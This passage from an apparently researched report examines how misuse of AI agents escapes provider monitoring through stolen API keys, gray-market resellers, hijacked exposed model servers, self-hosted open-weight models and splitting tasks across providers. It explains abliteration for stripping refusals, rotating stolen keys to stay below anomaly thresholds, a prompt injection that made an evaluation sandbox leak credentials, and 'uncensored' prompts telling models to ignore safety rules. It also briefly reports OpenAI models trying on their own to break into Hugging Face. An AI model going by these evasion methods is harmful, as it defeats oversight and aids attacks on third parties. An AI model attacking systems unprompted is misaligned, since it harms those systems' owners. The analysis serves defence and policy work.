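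By May, Anthropic was bringing back support for outside agent tools on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). This gives users less reason to disguise their software. But a false label on a request can still lead a provider to make mistakes if it uses the label to group an agent's work into sessions or to judge what is normal.

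### Who is responsible for watching

Providers' terms put much of the responsibility on the application maker. OpenAI's services agreement makes a customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through an application the customer built. xAI, which develops the Grok models, states in its enterprise terms that it has no direct contract with an application's users and that the customer is responsible to xAI for each of them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both an application's maker and its users. It holds people responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, though Anthropic also monitors for violations.

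Clauses like these determine whom the provider can hold responsible after misuse, but they don't specify how hard an application maker has to look for it. Some terms do require customers to help. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, requires schools and teachers to answer reasonable requests for information, including about their identity and how they use Claude.

OpenAI gives more specific advice for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. Before running each proposed tool call, the application should compare it with the job's approved scope, and ask a person about ambiguous or high-risk changes. It should also keep audit logs and stop if the review is unavailable. OpenAI treats these checks as separate from its own safeguards, so the provider and the application maker each have a chance to catch an attack.

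Application makers can often detect misuse better than the model provider can. A company that hosts its own agent may have the user's email address, payment history and past sessions, as well as the agent's plan and the code behind each tool. It can see what happened when a tool ran, even if the result never entered the model's context. If the agent uses models from several providers, the company may be the only one with the whole conversation. A company that sells security testing could also ask for proof that the user owns the target, which the provider has no easy way to check.

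Some application makers lack this view. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets businesses configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of these agents, and the businesses cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. PentAGI is a harder case because users install it on their own machines, so its detailed logs belong to whoever runs it, who may be the attacker.

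Some applications avoid the shared-key problem by asking users for their own keys, which gives the provider a separate account for each user. Windsurf, a coding tool, did this with its free users in June 2025 after Anthropic cut most of the capacity it supplied.

### Whether application makers look

Little public evidence shows how often application makers search for misuse. The AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of what they disclose about safety. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. For each agent, the researchers filled in eight safety fields, covering guardrails, isolation of the agent from other systems, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. They found no public information for 135 of the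 240 entries.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with agent tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. The project's summary, the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the model, which suggests that disclosure is weakest where different companies own the scaffold and the model.

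Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules. Each business decides whether to use them, much as the provider leaves the platform to decide how closely to monitor its customers.

None of the eight fields records whether a company searches its users' activity for misuse. The Index reports that 12 agents provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit, but this appears to concern what users can see of their own agents' activity. A company might have an excellent abuse team and never mention it in public. Only 23 percent of the companies responded to the researchers, and only four gave substantive comments. The Index therefore shows that outsiders cannot check whether most application makers look for misuse, but it does not show that they fail to look.

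Application makers can act against particular users when a provider wants them to. In January 2026, according to VentureBeat, xAI staff found that Claude models had stopped responding in Cursor, a coding application. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them that Cursor had attributed this to a new Anthropic policy toward major competitors. Cursor was presumably best placed to distinguish xAI's staff from its other users. But the policy protected Anthropic's business, and the people it affected worked for a known company. To find an extortionist who signed up under a false name, Cursor would have to examine what its users' agents were doing.

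## Stolen keys and unauthorised resellers

An API key is a string of characters that ties each request to an account, but it does not identify who is using it. If a thief copies a hospital's key, the provider may keep every prompt and response for 30 days and still attribute the thief's requests to the hospital.

Classifiers that read the text still work, because a command that steals a database looks much the same whichever account sends it. But the provider loses its knowledge of the person sending it, such as their payment details, past behavior and any earlier bans, and the thief benefits from the hospital's good reputation. Anthropic describes a stolen credential as cover for the thief, loot to sell, and computing power that somebody else pays for.

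### Attacks on other people's keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 (for "Generative Threat Group"), used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist had written a scanner that searched public software packages for keys developers had left in them, checked which keys worked, and rotated requests among those. This let the hacktivist's traffic blend in with that of the keys' owners.

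The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked, and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database copies. One theft, from a platform for managing political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a dark web search engine where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

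Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, stole AI keys during their break-ins and began using them for their own work. Over roughly three weeks, they used one such key to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to develop a shop for stolen payment cards, whose web address imitated that of the French national police. All of this activity appeared in the provider's billing records under a single paying customer.

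GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, and in one case demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The actor then turned to the AI industry and inserted malicious instructions into one AI vendor's automated sandbox, a supposedly isolated environment for running evaluations. The instructions caused the sandbox to reveal the credentials it held, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The actor then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor, at the vendor's expense. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

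A month and three weeks are both long times for a thief to use someone else's account. Neither figure is typical, though, because Anthropic chose notable cases and could not report thefts that nobody noticed. In each case the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic itself. Such thefts are hard for Anthropic to prevent because the keys leak from phone apps, public code and test systems that other companies run.

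### When a key starts to behave differently

A provider can still compare a key's current use with its past use. This works best for keys with a narrow, steady use. If a hospital's key has only ever been used to summarize patients' letters and is then used to run network scans, something is probably wrong, but the same scans might be routine for a security company's key.

The amount of traffic is another clue. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the cloud security company Sysdig, says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that an attacker who uses 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, but one who uses much less "might fly under the radar".

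How much a thief can use unnoticed depends on the victim's usual traffic. Suppose a large company sends 50,000 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the provider investigates when the count is three standard deviations above average. A thief who adds 2,000 requests a day raises the count by only 0.4 standard deviations, too little to trigger an investigation. At a small firm that averages 1,000 requests, with a standard deviation of 100, the same thief would raise it by 20 standard deviations. Dividing the work among several keys, as GTG-50029 did, makes the change on each key smaller. A sensitive alarm can also flag honest companies, whose traffic may triple on the day they launch a new product.

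The owner of the key is much better placed to notice misuse, because it knows what its own software was supposed to send. A hospital with good logs can tell that a request for a network scan did not come from its letter-writing program. But somebody has to check the logs, and often the first sign of misuse is the bill. Shivam (2026), reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike, describes attackers who use a company's AI services at its expense instead of stealing data or demanding ransom. A customer that checks its spending once a month could easily miss three weeks of this.

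Owners can limit the damage in advance. Morin recommends caps on spending and activity. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, a company that makes sign-in software, recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only with the models a program needs. A thief who finds a credential in a year-old phone app can't use it if it expired after an hour.

The provider's records become far more useful once the owner of a stolen key reports the theft, because the owner can identify its own requests and an investigator can attribute the rest to someone else. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider has no text of the requests, so the investigator must rely on whatever logs the customer holds. Even a complete set of the thief's requests may show only what the thief did, not who the thief is.

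### The reseller market

Most people who use an account that isn't theirs buy access from a reseller rather than stealing it themselves. The reseller passes their requests to the model through its own accounts or keys. Some resellers, such as OpenRouter, do this openly. Many others sell to people the provider refuses to serve, or sell access they obtained by fraud.

Unauthorised resellers have a large market in China, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models there. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an open trade on shopping sites and messaging apps, where sellers known as "transfer stations" offer Claude for as little as 10 percent of the official price. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office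 building who says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Nobody has a firm count of the sellers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of over 10,800 as well as the 80,000 in its title, and the two numbers presumably count different things.

These services can charge low prices because of how they get their accounts. Anthropic says they open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also use stolen keys. One seller, Poison Claude, advertised that it collected accounts with free promotional credits, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon's cloud service, and charged customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at the identity company Okta found it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Techzine's *First large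 scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that another marketplace, silver.inc, sold access at a 40 to 60 percent discount while the organizations whose systems it exploited paid full price.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free access in chat applications and coding tools into an API that other programs can use. Of these projects, 93 percent were created in 2026. Not every project is used to sell access, but each can make it harder for the provider to tell whose program is using the model.

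A student who buys cheap access to Claude to finish a thesis breaks Anthropic's rules, but that is not misuse in the sense used here. However, people with harmful aims buy from the same sellers. The operators of the fake dating apps relied on China-based resellers to obtain and rotate their access to models. Anthropic also found state-linked researchers using relays to reach Claude for biological work that could have peaceful and military uses.

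A reseller confuses the provider by putting many people behind one account and spreading one person over many accounts. Suppose a buyer asks the five revealing questions from the Bayes example, each in a separate session. If the reseller has 50 accounts and picks one at random each time, the chance that the questions go through five different accounts is 81 percent. The chance that they all go through the same account is 1 in 6.25 million.

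If the provider works out that the 50 accounts belong together, it can examine them as a group, but it has the same problem as with a shared application key. A fraudulent reseller is also unlikely to attach an identifier for each user, since identifiers would help the provider recognize the resale.

The reseller has the best records. Okta's researchers point out that such a service can read every prompt it forwards, and that its operator might leak or sell them. Some do sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained models on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries. So a full record of a buyer's misuse may exist, but whoever holds it is unlikely to report it.

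### The model sold and the model delivered

Some buyers do not get the model they paid for. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also installed a program that stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

That was deliberate fraud by one group, but two academic audits suggest that services in this market often supply the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the code behind published research and found 17 unofficial services used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services, using a method that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. In 11 of the 24 tests (46 percent),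 the model did not match the one advertised. On test services where the researchers knew the true model, the method wrongly flagged a correct model 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

Two of the services that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. In a few other mismatches, the model supplied seemed stronger than the one sold. For example, one service's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their result to the other 14 services, and the 46 percent is not an estimate for the whole market.

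In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at 20 relays (services that forward requests), half of which charged less than the official price. They asked questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, and compared the results with the official service. They flagged 7 of the 10 cheaper relays for at least one model, but only 2 of the other 10. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The sample was also not random.

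One cheap relay answered 70 percent of its Claude questions correctly, compared with 99 percent for the official model, and the gap was about as large when the researchers retested it about two weeks later. Other results were less stable. Seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model that the researchers retested gained or lost a flag.

This test can flag a relay that did not swap the model, because added instructions or stored answers could also lower the score. It can also miss a swap. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected it only 4 percent of the time. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The relays may have added hidden text or merely inflated the count. If they added text, the provider's record contains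 words that the customer never wrote.

Substitution can mislead an investigation. Police who find a Claude configuration on an attacker's laptop will ask Anthropic for the records, but Anthropic will have none if the reseller was sending the requests to an open-weight model on a rented machine.

Unauthorised reselling can also let a company see activity it would otherwise miss. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, probably affiliated with China's military, was analysing surveillance camera data to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could see this work only because of Moonshot's deception, since the customer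 had never chosen to use Claude.

### Banning a key and banning a person

When a provider bans someone who signed up under a real name, that person has to find another way to get access. Canceling a stolen key is less effective, because the thief may have others. It also disrupts the victim first, because their own programs stop working until they have a new key. Suspending the victim's whole account would penalize them for the theft.

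A new key can be stolen too if the thief still has access to the victim's systems. In a scheme similar to GTG-50021's, criminals set up fake AI services and persuaded visitors to install software that stole their credentials. After a victim's stolen credentials were reset, the software kept looking for new sessions and sent those to the criminals too. A new key does little good until the victim finds and removes the software.

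Resellers expect to lose accounts, so they keep spares. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Even a large ban may therefore interrupt service only briefly for a reseller's customers.

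Anthropic uses account details and signs of irregular activity to try to identify the organization behind a group of accounts, so that it can act against all of them together. This approach can also work against thieves. A thief who switches to a new key will often keep the same servers, tools and targets. GTG-50020, for example, attacked the thirty AI companies from infrastructure it had used before. A provider that recognizes such a pattern can block the next stolen key sooner, though it may still not know the thief's name.

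Anthropic can also require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This raises the cost of each account, but Qian finds that people have begun selling ways around every new control. They now sell phone verification and other people's biometric data, some of it from poor people who may not understand what they are giving up. An identity check passed with this data links the account to the person the data came from instead of the person using the account.

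Governments can act against the sellers themselves, which no provider can do with a ban. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to go after the network of resellers that serves China.

### Hijacked model servers

Some attackers do not need a key, because companies and hobbyists put model servers on the internet without a password. Sysdig (2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense, and people now also apply it to the use of exposed servers.

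The most detailed view of such an attack comes from a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, someone's agent mistook it for a real model and sent its complete instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the request included about 74 tool definitions, for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a network of infected machines. The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval and described reading passwords and keys as normal software development.

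The agent's targets included open model servers and the gateways through which companies reach their paid AI accounts. With either kind of access, the operators stay anonymous and avoid the bans a provider would impose on their own accounts. The agent also had tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers, so it could use the access it gained to look for more.

The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most were probes for models or configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys, rather than attacks by the agent. The decoy never ran the attacker's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) explains, so it recorded what the operators wanted the agent to do but not what the agent achieved elsewhere. Symantec did not say how many attackers there were or how many break-ins succeeded, according to TechRadar's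 *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

Other researchers have seen similar attempts. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that in March 2026 someone sent an Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt with the full instructions for Strix, an autonomous penetration-testing agent, and aimed it at a third party's live website. The instructions stated that the model had full authorization. In June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed server to run an automated hacking tool. Morin told IT Brew that the attacker was still testing the tool and that Sysdig did not see it used against anyone else.

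If the hijacked machine is a gateway to a commercial model, the provider receives the requests under the gateway owner's name, as it would with a stolen key. If the machine runs its own open-weight model, no provider receives the requests, and only the owner, who forgot to set a password, could notice the hijacking.

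## Agents run on downloaded models

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. Once a developer publishes that file, anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run the model without contacting the developer again.

Suppose the programmer with the calendar bug uses a downloaded model instead of OpenAI's. Codex makes the same three requests, but sends them to a model server on the same laptop. None of them reaches an AI company, so no company can screen them with a classifier or look them up later, and there is no account to ban.

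*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, compares weights to other software in that people can copy them, modify them and build them into products that the original developer will never see. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this loss of control as permanent and says that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor every copy, ban users or withdraw the model.

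The agent's actions can still leave traces. If it attacks a company's server, the company receives the attack traffic, but not the user's instructions or the rest of the agent's work.

### Three ways to run an open-weight model

Open-weight models can run on a home computer, but many run in data centers. Who can observe an agent depends on who owns the computer and who operates the model on it.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the prompts and answers | What others can observe |
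|---|---|---|
| The user's own machine | Only the user | Internet companies and websites see the agent's outside connections |
| Hardware that the user rents | The user, and possibly the hardware's owner | The owner sees the account, payments, hours of use and network traffic |
| A company that serves the model to customers | The serving company | The developer sees nothing unless it is also the serving company |

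A user who rents hardware is still self-hosting, because they install and operate the model themselves. The company that owns the machine knows who is paying, for which chips and for how long. It may be able to look inside the machine, but it doesn't handle requests to the model, so it wouldn't normally have a log of them. Routine checks would have to rely mainly on the customer's account and network traffic.

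A company that serves an open-weight model to customers is the provider. It receives the same kinds of text and account details that OpenAI receives for its own models, and it can screen requests, keep records and ban people, or do none of these. Someone who uses an open-weight model this way may therefore be as visible as a ChatGPT user or almost invisible, depending on the company.

A model with restricted access can later become available for anyone to download. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October the weights were public, and anyone could run the model without asking Z.ai.

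An investigator cannot tell from the name of a model or scaffold who holds the records, if anyone still does.

### Removing a model's refusals

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. When a company runs a model, it can back up those refusals with classifiers, records and bans. On a self-hosted model, only the user can add such measures, and the user can also modify the weights that produce the refusals.

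Abliteration is a change to the weights that weakens a model's tendency to refuse. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) cites research on 13 models which found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in that space. Altering the weights so that the state can't move in that direction mostly stops the model from refusing. The model keeps much of its other ability, which doesn't depend on that direction, though the change can do some damage.

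Iftach Orr of the company Alice measured the effect on five safety-trained models from different developers. Each model received 110 direct requests for harmful help, covering biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. Another model judged the answers, and people checked its judgments. Orr counted partial answers as refusals.

| Model | Complied before abliteration | Complied after |
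|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5% | 99.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 10.0% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 96.4% |
| All five | 5.8% | 98.0% |

Nemotron refused every request before it was modified and none afterward, so a high refusal rate in a developer's own tests does little to predict how a model will behave once someone has modified it. The altered models often still warned that the requested material was dangerous, then supplied it.

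These rates measure willingness, and Orr did not check whether the answers were correct or useful. The test also cut answers off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which is far less than an agent writes during a break-in. The largest of the five models has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. People have since published abliterated versions of stronger models, including GLM-5.3, but Orr's percentages may not apply to them.

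For some tasks, nobody needs to modify the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but not consistently enough to hinder the evaluation.

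Developers could make refusals harder to remove. Orr cites a training method that spreads the refusal signal over more of the model's answer. Abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10 percent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 percent in standard models. None of the five models in Orr's test used this method.

Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Abliteration cannot restore what a model never learned, although further training might. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent. The restricted model still outscored the previous Kimi model, so the filtering slowed the growth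 in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

### A hundred agents against one person

Shrivu Shankar, who writes a technology newsletter, tested what such models could do in practice by having about 100 agents try to break into his own online accounts. He rented GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and installed abliterated versions of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents ran in Codex CLI and had little information about him beyond his name.

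In five hours the agents got into five accounts. Three belonged to old side projects and demonstration programs that Shankar had written, and the agents got in by finding and using security flaws. They got into the other two with passwords, one of which they guessed by varying an old one. They did not get into his main email account, his password manager or his bank, and they found no new flaws in other companies' software. They also claimed to have found three other flaws, but these had no real effect or were unconvincing.

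Some agents instead made 16 attempts to trick Shankar, including meeting requests and replies to his posts on a discussion site. The messages looked machine-written and the links suspicious, but he admits he would probably have clicked one of the links if it had looked normal. Other agents found his phone number and home address by comparing free people-search sites with what his acquaintances had posted. They checked each detail against several sources because the sites each had small errors.

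The experiment had one target, a programmer with an unusual number of old projects on the internet, who knew the attack was coming. It is weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed against other people. Shankar considers the agents far less skilled than most human hackers. He worries more about their low price, which would let someone send agents after every employee of a company and wait for one to find a weak point.

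The traces were spread among many parties. OpenAI wrote the scaffold, but the prompts went to Shankar's rented machines. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had trained the models, received none of them. The company that rented out the GPUs could see a customer using them heavily for an afternoon, as most of its customers do. The websites recorded failed logins, and Shankar received more than a dozen password-reset emails. Some of the agents had scheduled messages, so attempts kept reaching him after he turned the GPUs off. A company hosting a real attacker's machines could likewise shut them down without ending the attack.

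### What the hardware costs

Shankar paid $210 for the GPUs, or $42 for each account the agents entered. He estimates that the same work would have cost about a fifth as much through a company that serves abliterated models, because it can process many customers' requests together on the same chips. The extra cost might matter to a spammer, but hardly to an extortionist who demands $1.5 million.

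The largest open-weight models need much more than a home computer. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a September 2026 report by Mozilla. At the $7 an hour that Shankar assumed for a B300, a closely related chip, eight would cost about $56 an hour, or $1,344 a day. A criminal group could afford that for a week, but few individuals would pay for a month.

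Smaller models are cheaper and weaker. On the general index in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Anyone who wants to run an agent at home, without a hosting company, has to accept that loss, but it shrinks with time. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the best AI within a year or less.

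Models served by companies are even cheaper. AISI estimated that, at developers' own prices, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Someone trying to save money therefore has a reason to use a provider, which might monitor their use, instead of a private machine.

### How far behind the open models are

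A downloaded model's usefulness to an attacker depends on how it compares with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score on some index.

Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about three months. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337 on a general index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only models the public could use, so the lag behind developers' unreleased models may be longer.

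For cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag about twice as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model for hacking, with earlier closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the October estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171.

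Part of the difference comes from comparing different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro shortened the general lag, but its weights came out in November, after Epoch AI's comparison. Moonshot had also deliberately limited the model's hacking ability, so the best open-weight model overall may not be the best one for an attacker.

In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. GLM-5.3 had still not quite matched either by October, about six months later.

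The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days by the time Raschka wrote. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month when Epoch AI made its estimate.

Finally, the two calculations use different indexes. Epoch AI's own estimates allow a closer comparison. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the general lag at an average of four months since January. This suggests that cybersecurity accounts for two or three months of the difference, although the estimates were made five months apart.

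Other tests have produced different results. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because some of the public questions were in the models' training data. On CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the goals in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81 percent for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder break-in, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

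Open models seem to be weakest at long attacks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated many-step attacks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

A model that is six months behind can still do a lot of damage. The Decoder reports that British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could turn any of 41 software flaws into a full exploit, meaning a working attack that takes control of the program, while the leading American models managed 20. But by late October, Epoch AI's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started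 from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### The case for publishing weights

The lack of telemetry is also one of the main reasons honest people want these models. A bank that runs one on its own hardware does not have to negotiate over who may read its prompts, because they never leave the bank. AISI adds that users can adapt open models to particular tasks and need not worry that a provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

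Open models also help defenders of computer networks. Moonshot argues that they let more organizations inspect and repair their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used some of them in July to fight off OpenAI's models, which were trying on their own to break into its systems.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about and supports open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even after an accidental release of Claude Mythos's weights. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence of much change. Then came a wave of critical security flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" was perhaps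 not the right word for a costly period of repairs. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a website set up for the attack.

Lambert's evidence would be good for ruling out a catastrophe, because people notice when banks and hospitals stop working. It is much weaker for ruling out a steady rise in ordinary crime, because a victim can know that someone stole a database without being able to tell whether an agent did it, let alone one running on GLM-5.3.

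### Counting models that nobody watches

Download figures show that people want models without refusals. In early 2026, Orr counted more than 4,800 models on Hugging Face labeled "abliterated", meaning altered to remove refusals, with over 3.5 million downloads. These downloads don't measure the number of users, because one person may download a model several times or share a single copy with many others. Many users have honest reasons, such as repairing security flaws that an ordinary model refuses to discuss.

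SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, spent 293 days scanning for computers that accepted outside connections to Ollama, a program for self-hosting models. They found 175,108 in total, nearly half of which supported the tool calls that agents depend on. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 stayed online persistently and accounted for most of the observations.

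The researchers could also read some system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. According to a Reuters article that Newsmax published, these were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, and the researchers judged that 7.5 percent of the visible prompts could enable harm. That is about 1.9 percent of all the models they observed. The total could range from 1.9 percent, if none of the hidden prompts were harmful, to 77 percent, if all of them were. The scan can't narrow this range because the owners who left their prompts visible may differ from the rest.

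SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" prompts that explicitly told the model to ignore its safety rules on at least 201 computers. If a quarter of the 175,108 computers had visible prompts, 7.5 percent of those would be about 3,300, so the count of "potentially" harmful prompts must use a broader definition of harm. A prompt shows only how someone set up a model. The researchers did not see the requests people sent, so they could not count crimes or tell an owner's use from a stranger's.

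Most of the computers probably ran fairly weak models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all far less capable than GLM-5.3. Such models can write spam but would be bad at breaking into computer systems.

Most importantly, the scan could find only computers that were open to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The count would miss anyone who kept that default, put the server behind a password-protected connection or used a different program. That includes Shankar's experiment, if he secured his servers, and probably most competent criminals.

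## Operations that use several providers

An attacker can use commercial and downloaded models in the same operation. A single program can send one task to Claude, another to DeepSeek and a third to a downloaded model on a rented machine, and each company receives only the requests sent to it.

Suppose an extortionist wants to steal a clinic's patient records. One company's model lists the clinic's public websites and the software they run. A second company's model writes a program that copies a large database in small pieces, and a third company's model polishes a firm letter demanding payment. No request would raise an alarm by itself, because a web design agency might make the first, the clinic's own technician the second and a debt collector the third. Each company has a record of only its own part, and the complete record is on the extortionist's computer.

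Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. For example, someone can give the hard but harmless steps to a strong model and the easy but harmful ones to a weak model that does not refuse.

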